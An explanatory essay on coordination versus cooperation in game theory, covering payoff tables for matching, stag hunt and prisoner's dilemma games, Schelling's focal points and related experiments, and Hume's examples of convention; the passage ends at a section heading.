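# Coordination versus cooperation: does cooperation require a temptation to defect?

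## What are common-interest and mixed-motive games?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Game theorists distinguish two ways people can miss a gain open to all of them. They may want the same thing but not settle on the same way of getting it, or they may be in a situation where each person does better by letting the others down. In everyday English, people use "cooperation" for avoiding either failure, but writers on the subject disagree about whether the word should cover both.

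Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road in a country without traffic laws. Each can keep left or right, and neither cares which, as long as they pass safely. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they collide. Now suppose two traders have agreed to exchange goods by post. Each wants the other's goods more than their own, but would most like to receive a parcel and send nothing. If both send nothing, neither receives a parcel.

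Both pairs can miss a joint gain, but whether both have a problem of cooperation is disputed. The traders have one by anyone's definition. The drivers are harder to classify because neither has any reason to let the other down; they only have to make the same guess. The dispute is partly about what the word means, but research fields use the word to define their scope, including cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people.

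### How to read a payoff table

The drivers' situation fits in a small table, which game theorists call a matching game.

| Matching | Driver 2: left | Driver 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Driver 1 picks a row and Driver 2 picks a column, neither knowing the other's choice. The cell where row and column cross is the outcome. Its first number is Driver 1's payoff and its second is Driver 2's.

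A payoff measures how much a player wants an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, not just money or self-interest. If the numbers in a table are only sums of money, a rational player may pass up the larger sum out of concern for the other player, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes in *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005). A trader who would hate to cheat is therefore less tempted than the price of the goods suggests, and may not be tempted at all.

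A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. We can find the equilibria by checking whether either player would gain by switching alone from each cell. At left-left, a driver who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1, so left-left is an equilibrium, and so is right-right. At left-right, either driver would gain by switching, so it is not an equilibrium. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains why equilibria matter for prediction. Everyone can believe a forecast of how a game will go and still act rationally in fulfilling it only if the forecast is an equilibrium, because otherwise at least one player would gain by acting differently.

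A choice is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the other player does. Neither driver has a dominant choice, because left is best if the other driver chooses left, and right is best if the other chooses right. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if at least one player prefers it and no player likes it less. Passing safely is a Pareto improvement on colliding, since it is better for both drivers.

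### Four more games

Suppose two friends have lost each other in a town with two cafés, and both like the same café better. This is the Hi-Lo game.

| Hi-Lo | Player 2: Hi | Player 2: Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hi-Hi and Lo-Lo are both equilibria. Lo-Lo is one because a player who expects the other to go to the worse café gets 1 by going there too and 0 by going to the better one. Both players do better at Hi-Hi than at Lo-Lo, and nearly anyone would choose Hi, but Hi is not dominant and the definition of equilibrium does not favor Hi-Hi. Theories of focal points, which are joint choices that stand out, address how people settle on one equilibrium. Matching and Hi-Lo are both pure-common-interest games, meaning that any change of outcome that raises one player's payoff also raises the other's.

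The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

There are again two equilibria, stag-stag and hare-hare, and both players prefer stag-stag. Unlike in Hi-Lo, a player can avoid risk by hunting hare. Skyrms (2001) uses these payoffs in *The Stag Hunt* and points out that a hunter who thinks the other equally likely to hunt stag or hare should hunt hare, because stag is then worth 2 on average (half of 4) and hare is worth a certain 3. Hunting stag is the better choice only for someone who thinks the other is more than 75% likely to hunt stag too. On Skyrms's account, rational players can still reach the better equilibrium, but they need some trust.

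The game theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published the battle of the sexes in 1957. A man and a woman want to spend the evening together, but he prefers a prize fight and she prefers the ballet, and they cannot talk beforehand.

| Battle of the sexes | Woman: fight | Woman: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Man: fight** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Man: ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both ways of meeting are equilibria, and both players prefer either one to an evening apart. But neither meeting is a Pareto improvement on the other, because if the players switch, one loses what the other gains.

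Last comes the traders' game, the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the name comes from a later story about two prisoners, each of whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The entry *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also has a version about exchange. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one; Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one; each may keep their cap or hand it over. Say each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If both keep, each has 1. If both give, each has 3. A player who gives and gets nothing back has 0, and a player who keeps and receives has both caps, worth 4. Put 5 in place of that 4, which leaves the order of the payoffs as it was, and the table is this:

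| Prisoner's dilemma | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore the dominant strategy for both players, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would do better if both cooperated. Flood and Dresher saw the game as evidence against the view that a game's equilibria are its natural solutions.

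### R, T, S and P

Four letters stand for the payoffs in these games. R (reward) is what each player gets if both cooperate, and P (punishment) is what each gets if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). The temptation to defect is T − R, the gain from defecting when the other player cooperates.

| Game | "Cooperate" means | R | T | S | P | T − R |
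|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | keep left (an arbitrary label) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Hi-Lo | choose Hi | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Stag hunt | hunt stag | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | hand over the goods | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The labels "cooperate" and "defect" do not fit the battle of the sexes well. If "cooperate" means going to the event the other player prefers, two players who both cooperate go to different events and get 0 each.

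The four games other than the prisoner's dilemma each have a further equilibrium in which the players choose at random. These equilibria show that people with no conflict of interest can lose a good deal by failing to form the same expectation. In Hi-Lo, suppose the other player chooses Hi with probability *p*. Then Hi is worth 2*p* on average and Lo is worth 1 − *p*, and the two are equal when *p* is 1/3. If both players choose Hi with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each averages 2/3, which is less than the 1 they would get by always meeting at the worse café. In the matching game, each player tosses a coin and averages 1/2. In the battle of the sexes, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3; they meet with probability 4/9 and average 2/3. In the stag hunt, each player hunts stag with probability 3/4 and averages 3, the same as they would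 get for certain by hunting hare.

That loss has a different cause from the traders' loss, as becomes clear when the players move in turn. If one hunter has already set out for the stag in full view, the other does best to follow, so a stag hunt with successive moves is of little interest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A driver who sees the other keep left will keep left too. In the battle of the sexes, whoever moves first gets the evening they prefer. But a trader who has already received the parcel still gains by sending nothing, and the other trader, foreseeing this, does not send the first one. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, and both lose their harvest.

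Talk also works differently in the two kinds of game. Myerson observes that players stuck in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt could escape it through leadership or by jointly affirming their friendship. In a prisoner's dilemma, promises of friendship can't be trusted, because whoever makes them would do better by defecting. The drivers and the hunters need to know what the other will do, but the traders may already know that the other will defect.

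### Schelling's range, from pure coordination to pure conflict

Game theory in the 1950s had its best results on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and theorists applied the same methods to all other games. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) proposed treating zero-sum games, such as chess and pursuit, as one end of a range. At the opposite end he put games of pure common interest, such as charades and rendezvous, in which the players rank all outcomes alike and so win or lose together. Games in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict lie between the two ends.

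Schelling uses an example in which changing only the payoffs changes the type of game. Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win a prize for getting off at the same station, whichever it is, the game is pure coordination. If both gain by meeting but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another, the game is mixed and has the structure of the battle of the sexes.

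Schelling also described this range geometrically. Each outcome is a point on a graph, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. The points all lie on a rising line in a game of pure common interest and on a falling line in a game of pure conflict. A game is mixed if at least one pair of points slopes up and at least one pair slopes down. In Hi-Lo, the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) all lie on one rising line. The prisoner's dilemma is mixed because (1, 1) and (3, 3) slope up, while (5, 0) and (0, 5) slope down. By this criterion the battle of the sexes and the stag hunt are also mixed, although a stag hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who stays at his post. Other formal tests classify these borderline games differently.

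Pure common interest is easily lost. Two partners may agree that outcome A beats B and B beats C, but disagree over whether B beats an even chance of A or C. So if players can choose at random, agreeing on the ranking is not enough, and Schelling required the points representing their payoffs to lie on a straight line. Matching and Hi-Lo meet this requirement because the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell. Payments between players can also create a conflict, since one partner could threaten to wreck the joint effort unless the other pays.

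Schelling thought that most real situations lie between pure conflict and pure common interest, and he argued for this mainly by showing that pure conflict is rare. He wrote that it would arise in a war of complete extermination, but otherwise not even in war. Enemies who can avoid or limit mutual damage have a common interest in doing so. A union on strike does not want to bankrupt the employer, and its most successful strike may be one that never happens. Even a threat of massive destruction deters only if the enemy can expect to be spared for complying, so deterrence is a kind of bargain. Schelling said less about why pure common interest is rare, but his conditions for it are strict. The players must rank every outcome alike, and it must be evident to them that they do. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained why it had awarded him the economics prize, it credited him with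 the view that almost all decisions involving several people mix common and conflicting interests.

That claim is about kinds of situation, not how often each kind comes up. A commuter keeps to the correct side of the road and steps around people in corridors many times a day, but may go years without a strike or a price war. Schelling, unlike Luce and Raiffa, did not consider the coordination end of the range trivial. Each player's best choice in a coordination game depends on what the other expects, which depends in turn on what the other thinks the first expects. This interdependence is what makes something a game of strategy. Schelling mentions an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz that put both ends of the range into one game. Two teams of three played against each other by telephone, with all six people on a single open line and no chance to agree on a code beforehand. The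 two teams' interests were completely opposed, but teammates shared the same interests and had to work out how to act together while their opponents listened.

Players in a common-interest game are "partners" and players in a zero-sum game are "opponents", but Schelling could find no good word for players who are both. He settled on calling their game a "mixed-motive game". "Mixed" describes the players' relation to each other, which is part partnership and part contest, rather than any confusion about what they want.

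Where a situation falls on the range also depends on how much of it the payoff table includes. Skyrms shows this by repeating the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed 0.6 chance of another round each time, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. The players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" rule, under which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. With the payoffs above, two trigger players average 7.5 each (3 × 2.5) and two constant defectors 2.5 each. When a defector meets a trigger player, the defector gets 5 once and then 1 a round, averaging 6.5 in total, and the trigger player averages 1.5. Because 6.5 is less than the 7.5 from cooperating, there is no longer a temptation to defect against a trigger player. The repeated game is a stag hunt, in which constant defection by both players remains an equilibrium. Two traders who expect to do business again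 may therefore be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

### Three things "cooperation" may name

Part of the disagreement about the drivers comes from using one word for different things.

"Cooperation" can refer to a kind of situation, as in "a cooperation problem." Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, uses the word broadly in this sense. He counts the prisoner's dilemma as a hard problem of cooperation, the stag hunt as a less hard one, and a game he calls Prisoner's Delight, with R = 3, T = 2, S = 1 and P = 0, as an easy one. In his example, two men sit one behind the other in a rowboat, each with a full set of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Each prefers to row whether or not the other does. Cooperation is therefore dominant, and neither man is tempted to defect or needs to guess what the other will do. People who reserve the word for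 situations in which T is greater than R would say that the rowers have no cooperation problem.

"Cooperation" can mean a motive or intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reading of the prisoner's dilemma as a choice between selfishness and altruism, in which cooperating makes the other player better off and oneself worse off. But the motive need not involve sacrifice. *Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) describes people who want the best total result for their group and reason as a group, asking "what should we do?" and then doing their own part. The paper applies this account both to coordination and to social dilemmas, where individually reasonable choices can leave everyone worse off than they could be. A person can have this motive in Hi-Lo as well as in the prisoner's dilemma.

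"Cooperation" may also name a result. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, use "mutualistic cooperation" to mean reaching the outcome that is best for everybody in a common-interest game. In this sense, two friends who both go to the better café have cooperated, even though neither was tempted to defect.

Game theorists also use "cooperative" in a technical sense separate from all of these. "Cooperative" game theory starts from the binding agreements players could make, while "non-cooperative" game theory starts from the choices open to each player separately. All five games above, including Hi-Lo, are non-cooperative in this sense, whether or not the players help each other.

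Situation, motive and result don't always occur together. A trader who sends the parcel in good faith and receives nothing had the motive, but the exchange failed. Two traders who both meant to cheat still complete the exchange if their clerks post the goods by mistake. If both drivers keep left, they achieve the result, though their situation never tempted either of them to do otherwise. Whether they had the motive depends on the drivers, since one may be thinking only of his own car while another may be trying to help both cars get through.

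## How do people coordinate when they want the same thing?

The two drivers on the narrow road have to make the same choice, but their payoffs give them no basis for choosing. Standard game theory also doesn't prescribe choosing Hi in Hi-Lo. Yet people generally coordinate on the best outcome in games of common interest, as Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014) note in *Explaining strategic coordination*.

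### Can logic pick a meeting place?

An obvious answer is that one option often stands out, and sensible people will choose it. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to prove this in 1975. *Focal Points* (Janssen, 1997) explains where his attempt fails.

Two people want to meet at one of two London railway stations, Marylebone or St Pancras. Each gets 5 if they meet and 0 if they don't. One is coming from Leicester, which has more trains to St Pancras, so St Pancras stands out. Gauthier redescribed the choice as one between seeking the station that stands out and ignoring the clue and picking a station at random. If both seek the station that stands out, each gets 5, but if either picks at random, they meet half the time and each averages 2.5. Both seeking it is therefore the only best equilibrium of the redescribed game, and Gauthier held that rational players do their part in a best equilibrium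 when there is only one.

Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, objected that he had left out an option. Anyone who can think of going to the station that stands out can also think of going to the one that doesn't. If both players do the latter, they will meet at Marylebone and get 5 each. With this option added, the players again face two equally good equilibria.

A past success has the same weakness as a clue, because the two people can't work out by logic alone how to use it. Suppose they met at St Pancras last week and have only two stations to choose from. They will meet again if both go back or if both switch. A third station would help, because they could then switch to different stations, so only going back would be sure to bring them together.

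Most people would go back to St Pancras without hesitating. So either they rely on something that logic does not supply, or the theory omits information that they use.

### Schelling's questions

Schelling thought that the theory had left out the clues that turn one joint choice into a focal point. Myerson explains that anything in the players' shared culture, history or surroundings that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it. Once they expect it, each has a good reason to play their part. Because the clue changes what people expect without changing the payoffs, it can select among equilibria but can't create one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would still gain by defecting, however conspicuous mutual cooperation might be.

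Schelling's examples included a couple who lose each other in a big store and two parachutists who land apart and want to meet. He also put nine questions to what he called "an unscientific sample of respondents". In the best known, you have to meet a stranger in New York City tomorrow, but the two of you have not agreed on a time or place. The most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station, by the information booth. The answer depends on who is asked. The American Economic Association notes in *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) that New Yorkers from other parts of the city, or those who never take the trains that run through the station, might well choose somewhere else.

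In another question, people chose heads or tails, with a reward for matching. Schelling counted 36 heads and 6 tails. In a third, people wrote down any positive number and tried to match one another, and two-fifths wrote 1. When they had no need to match, people wrote a wide variety of numbers, with no common favourite.

Schelling reconstructed the reasoning behind the answer 1. Someone who looks for the most popular number finds too many candidates, among them 3 and 7. Someone who asks which number is unique, or which rule would leave no doubt, may notice that the positive numbers have a smallest member. This argument is logical, but it depends on first choosing to look for the smallest number, and that choice isn't a logical deduction. Many other numbers are unique in some way; 2 is the only even prime, for example, but few people would expect a stranger to choose it. No such argument exists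 for heads or tails, since nothing makes heads logically better. Schelling concluded that logic helps, but "usually not until imagination has selected some clue to work on".

He also argued that players who follow a theory of rational play should do at least as well as people who play without one. A theorist who removes the names of the options and leaves only the payoffs discards information that could help every player, and rational players would not agree to lose it. He did not expect theorists to find focal points by calculation, which he compared to proving by formal deduction that a particular joke is bound to be funny.

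### Two ingredients, measured

The economist Michael Bacharach later defined the roles of imagination and logic more exactly, using an example that Janssen also discusses. Two players each choose one of ten wooden blocks and win a prize if they choose the same one. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red. One of the red blocks has a wavy grain, which a player might not notice, and the other nine blocks have a straight grain.

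Everyone notices the colours. A player who notices nothing else can't tell the two yellow blocks apart, so the best plan is to pick one of them at random. Two players who do this will match half the time, whereas two who each picked a random red block would match one time in eight. A player who also notices the grain can choose the one wavy block, but that choice wins only if the partner has noticed the grain too.

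Let *v* be the probability that the partner has noticed the grain. If players who notice it choose the wavy block, each of them wins with probability *v*. If they ignore it and everyone takes a yellow block, each wins with probability 1/2. So in Bacharach's theory, players who notice the grain choose the wavy block when *v* is above 1/2 and a yellow one when it is below. The players' imagination determines *v*, and they use logic to weigh it against how rare each kind of block is.

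In this model, two attentive people with the same aim can also miss each other. Suppose *v* is 0.6 and each player notices independently of the other. Both notice with probability 0.36, in which case they match. Only one notices with probability 0.48, in which case they miss. Neither notices with probability 0.16, in which case they match half the time. The overall success rate is 0.36 + 0.08, or 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 they would have achieved if neither had looked at the grain.

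Janssen argues that the theory is hard to test if researchers can learn what players noticed only from what they chose, because they can then fit it to almost any choice by picking a suitable *v*. Bacharach and a colleague therefore tried to measure separately how likely people were to think of each feature.

### How often do people match?

Schelling's questions were informal, and he had no standard measure of how well his respondents did. Janssen credits Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden with the first controlled experiments on whether people use focal points in games where they only need to match. They reported some of their results in *The Nature of Salience* (1994).

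They measured success with a coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. Suppose ten people try to match on a city in England, and six write London, three Manchester and one Leeds. Ten people make 45 pairs, of which 15 match on London and 3 on Manchester, so the index is 18/45, or 0.40. If people chose at random among *n* options, the index would average 1/*n*.

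The index can be much lower than the share of people who give the most popular answer. Two-fifths of Schelling's respondents wrote the number 1, but two respondents drawn at random would both have written 1 only about 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

By this measure, the people in the controlled experiments did very well on some questions. Janssen reports an index of 0.80 when they had to name a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. An index of 0.80 means that roughly 80% or more must have named the same manufacturer, because the chance of matching a random partner can't be higher than the share of people who gave the most popular answer.

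People agreed much less when they weren't rewarded for matching answers. Many named their birth year or home town, according to the American Economic Association. When matching was rewarded, most named the current year, 1990, and London. They set aside the first answer that came to mind and looked for one that a stranger would also think of.

Mehta and her colleagues distinguished three ways of choosing. With primary salience, people give the first answer that comes to mind. With secondary salience, they expect their partner to do that and choose the answer most likely to match. With Schelling salience, they look for a rule that would lead both of them to the same answer if both followed it. The gap between the two groups counts against primary salience as the explanation of successful matching, but it is compatible with either of the other two. Someone might write "London" because they expect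 others to think of it first, or because "name the biggest city" is a good rule for two people to share.

Whatever answer people converge on, an observer can say afterwards that it stood out. To guard against this, the three economists wrote down three rules of selection in advance and tested them on ten assignment games, in which players had to assign objects in the same way as their partner. The rules yielded predictions for eight of the games, and in seven of these the predicted answer was the most common one. But players coordinated almost as well in the other two games, so they were evidently finding clues that the researchers had not thought of.

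### Predicting the other person or finding a joint rule

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the two remaining explanations against each other in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, which is based on prediction, people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Some just pick what appeals to them, others choose the best response to those people, and others respond to a mixture of both groups. According to team reasoning, people start by asking "what should we do?"

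The experimenters used three instructions. "Pick" meant choosing any option from a list, "Guess" meant guessing what someone else had picked, and "Coordinate" meant two people trying to choose the same option.

Coordinators could answer differently from pickers and guessers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the options are apple, mango, cherry and onion, and pickers slightly prefer mango. Guessers should then say mango. If coordinators also base their answers on a prediction of what people pick, they should say mango too, and in larger numbers. But a pair looking for a rule they can share may notice that onion is the only option that isn't a fruit. The rule "choose the odd one out" would lead both of them to onion, which hardly anyone would pick or guess.

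One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. These results are hard to explain with a single theory of focal points. The simplest reading is that people can reason in both ways, and that the task and setting affect which they use. We therefore can't tell from a successful match which kind of reasoning produced it.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, looked for the conditions that favour each kind of reasoning. In their games, players could match in three ways, two of which had the same structure, so players had no good way to choose between those two. For example, two people might each get 10 if they meet at either of two cafés, 9 if they meet at a third, and nothing if they don't meet. If each picks one of the first two cafés at random,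 they will meet half the time and average 5. If both go to the third, they get 9 for certain. The third café is therefore the best joint plan, even though meeting there is worth less than meeting at either of the others. Faillo and his colleagues found that people were less likely to reason about what was best for the pair when the best joint plan had this kind of disadvantage, and more likely to when it gave the two players more equal payoffs than the alternatives.

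### A bad outcome without temptation

In most of the questions so far, all the answers were worth the same. Other experiments use a game in which one joint choice is best for everybody. In the best known of these, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), large groups nearly always ended up at the worst equilibrium.

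*Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford 1997) describes an experiment in which groups of 14 to 16 people played the minimum-effort game. Each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7, called an effort, without talking to the others. Each then received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone had chosen, minus 10 cents times their own number. Groups usually played ten rounds, and the experimenters announced the lowest number after each one.

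| Your own choice | Lowest choice is 7 | Lowest choice is 4 | Lowest choice is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | not possible | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | not possible | not possible | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns $1.30. A player who chooses 6 instead saves 10 cents of effort but lowers the minimum by one, which costs them 20 cents and leaves them with $1.20, so nobody is tempted to defect. The same is true at every level, so there are seven equilibria in which everyone chooses the same number, and each pays everyone more than the one below it.

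The game is a stag hunt with more people and more options. Choosing 1 earns 70 cents whatever the others do, while choosing 7 can earn from 10 cents to $1.30, depending on what they do. Crawford compares it to a faculty meeting that can't begin until everyone has arrived. They all want it to start on time, but nobody wants to wait for a latecomer, so each tries to arrive when they expect the last person to.

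Coordination is harder in larger groups because small doubts about each person add up. Suppose a player is choosing between 7 and 1 and thinks each of the others will also choose one of those two numbers. Choosing 7 is worth the risk only if the chance that every other player chooses 7 is at least one half. With one partner, the player needs to be only 50% sure that the partner will choose 7. With 14 others choosing independently, the player needs to be about 95% sure of each one, because 0.95 to the 14th power is roughly one half.

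In the first round, 31% of the players chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. But one low choice sets the minimum for everyone. Players who had chosen more than the minimum saw that they had paid for effort that earned them nothing, so they chose lower numbers in later rounds. No player could raise the minimum alone. By the tenth round, about 70% of the players were choosing 1. Each of them earned 70 cents that round, when all the players could have earned $1.30.

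The same people then played in pairs, with a new partner each round and the lower of the two numbers deciding their pay. In the first paired round, 37% chose 7, a slightly larger share than at the start of the experiment. After that, their choices settled very slowly, with little or no trend. Many were willing to try again with only one other person to worry about, even though watching a large group's choices fall to the lowest number might have taught them not to rely on others.

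Theories based only on the payoffs predicted these first choices badly. If people chose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, they would all have chosen 7, but only 31% did. If they chose the equilibrium that is safest given their doubts about each other, everyone in the large groups would have chosen 1, but only 2% did.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil later ran a version with groups of nine in which pay depended on the middle number chosen instead of the lowest, so one cautious person could no longer lower everyone's pay. These groups settled at the middle choice from their first round rather than sliding lower. In the main version, all six groups settled below the best outcome.

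The experimenters then auctioned the nine places in this game among 18 people before every round. All eight groups that played this way reached the best equilibrium within three to five rounds. The bidding pushed the price of a place so high that a player could earn it back only if the group chose 7, so buying a place showed the other players that the buyer expected 7. The auction left the rules of the game unchanged and gave players new information only about one another's expectations.

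### Adding a little conflict

Schelling believed that focal points would also work when players preferred different matches. He called this tacit bargaining, or bargaining without communication. One of his examples changes the heads-or-tails game so that if both players choose heads, one gets $3 and the other $2, and if both choose tails, the amounts are reversed. In another, two people each write down a claim to part of $100 and are paid only if the claims total no more than $100. In a third, two army commanders want as much territory as they can get without a fight, and each must decide where to stop.

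The player who gets $2 if both choose heads would get $3 if both chose tails. But trying for $3 may leave both with nothing, and each expects the other to think of heads. Schelling thought the player should accept heads: "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". Among his own respondents, 16 of the 22 people whom heads favoured chose it, and so did 15 of the 22 whom it did not favour.

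Later evidence gave this idea less support. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested it with two Chicago skyscrapers, one of them the famous Sears Tower. They asked each person to imagine a game in which that person and a randomly chosen University of Chicago student each choose a building (*Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*). When both buildings paid the two players equally, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. At that rate, two randomly paired people would choose the same building 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

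The researchers then changed the payoffs so that each player did slightly better at a different building. Only 60% of 99 people now chose the Sears Tower. If 60% of the players on each side choose it, a pair will match 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% they would get by tossing coins. The Sears Tower was as famous as before, and players who failed to match would still have missed out on nearly everything they could gain.

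In some of their other two-option games, a payoff difference of 2% was enough to push the matching rate below one half. Confusion alone would not produce that result, because people choosing at random match half the time. The rate falls below half only when the two sides favor opposite options. If 70% of one side choose the first option and 70% of the other side choose the second, they match only 42% of the time.

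Crawford and colleagues suggest that the players reasoned a limited number of steps ahead, as in cognitive hierarchy theory. An example with invented beliefs shows how this can make players miss each other. Say each player gets 5.10 for meeting at their own favourite place and 5 for meeting at the other's. Ann thinks Ben is 60% likely to go to his favourite. Going there is worth 3 to her on average (5 × 0.6), and going to her own is worth about 2 (5.10 × 0.4), so she goes to his. Ben reasons the same way about Ann and goes to hers, so they miss each other. If both think one step further, each expects the other to give way, so both go to their own favourite and miss again.

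A larger difference can reverse the pattern. If each player's favourite is worth 10 and the other option is still worth 5, Ann gets 4 on average by insisting and 3 by giving way, so she insists. This fits the finding that the pattern of misses changed in complicated ways with the size of the payoff difference. Players who reason this way use a famous name only to break ties. They start from it when the payoffs are equal, but even a tiny difference leads them to think about the payoffs instead.

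### Why focal points can still help

Labels can be useful in real disputes, not only as tie-breakers. In *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems*, Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui (2013) studied people who had to divide valuable discs on a table without communicating. The position of the discs did not affect their value, but each player had a base on the table, and some discs lay closer to one base than to the other. The layout suggested that each player should take the discs on their own side. This helped players avoid claiming the same disc even when their interests conflicted, although such clues worked less well than they do when players have nothing to disagree about.

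The same four researchers later let pairs of players negotiate over the discs by computer for 90 seconds, in an experiment the American Economic Association describes. If both players were still claiming the same disc when time ran out, neither received anything. Many pairs held out over the most valuable disc until one player backed down just before the end. Even so, in one game where the layout favoured the left-hand player, that player earned 10% more on average over 72 matches. This is weaker evidence about coordination because the players could have agreed in words, but it suggests that a clue with no bearing on the payoffs can influence who gives way.

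The skyscraper and disc results can both be true if conflict weakens a focal point without making it useless. The two results rest on different comparisons. Crawford and colleagues compared the same focal point with and without conflict, and found that it was much less effective under conflict. The claim that focal points still help compares players who have a focal point with players who have none.

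The clue is also more useful in the disc game than in the game with two options. Players with two options can easily see them as "the one that favours me" and "the one that favours you", and a building's name does little to settle who should yield. Players facing a table of discs have many possible divisions to consider, and most pairs of claims clash or leave discs unclaimed. The rule "each takes the nearer ones" assigns every disc, and a player who dislikes the result has to think of another complete division and hope that the other player thinks of it too. This seems a plausible reason why the clue keeps more of its influence in the disc game, though other differences between the experiments could also have played a part.

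These experiments show that coordination can be easy or hard even when no one is tempted to defect. Strangers who want to match can settle on the same car manufacturer four times out of five. But fifteen people who would all gain if everyone chose 7, and could gain nothing by undercutting each other, can end up choosing 1. Differences of interest still matter, and even a very small one can make coordination harder, because people who were looking for the obvious answer now also have to settle who should give way.

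## Is following a convention a way of cooperating?

The strangers in those experiments usually faced a problem once and had to look for a clue. A driver already knows which side of the road people keep to. She follows a convention, a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, even though another regularity would have worked as well. By following it, she solves a coordination problem many times a day. Whether she is also cooperating with the drivers she passes depends on what a convention is and on whether cooperation is defined by payoffs or by intentions.

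### Hume's rowers and farmers

David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* contains two examples that still frame the question. In the section *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume wrote that two men who row a boat together do so by "agreement or convention", although neither has promised the other anything. He needed a kind of agreement without promises because he thought that promising itself rests on convention. The rowers share "a general sense of common interest". Each sees that rowing suits him if the other rows too, each shows the other that he sees this, and each rows on the assumption that the other will. Hume thought that languages and the use of gold and silver as money developed gradually in the same way.

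The rowers' game depends on what they are choosing. If they are choosing a pace, they are in a matching game with many options, since any shared pace moves the boat smoothly. If each has one oar and is choosing whether to row, they are in a stag hunt. Hume wrote in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* that such a task "loses all advantage if only one perform". A man who rows alone tires himself and gets nowhere, so he would rather rest if the other rests. But as long as each man wants to cross more than he wants to rest, neither gains by resting while the other rows.

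The farmers, whose corn ripens a day apart, are worse off. In Hume's *Of the obligation of promises*, the farmer whose corn ripens second has no kindness for his neighbour, knows that the neighbour has none for him, and expects no help in return if he helps first. So he stays at home, and the neighbour does the same the next day.

Suppose a farmer loses 1 by helping, and the man he helps gains 3. If both help, each gains 2 overall, and if neither does, each gets 0. A farmer who takes help and gives none gains 3, and the other loses 1. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in which the players act in turn, so the farmers are in the same position as the two traders.

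Hume thought that people could only redirect the farmers' selfishness, not cure it. If two neighbours expect to deal with each other again, each will return a favour to keep the favours coming. People also invented the promise, a form of words by which a speaker accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks it. Hume called this a convention too, so his use of the word covers both the rowers' shared rhythm and the practice that gets the farmers to help each other.

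### Lewis's definition

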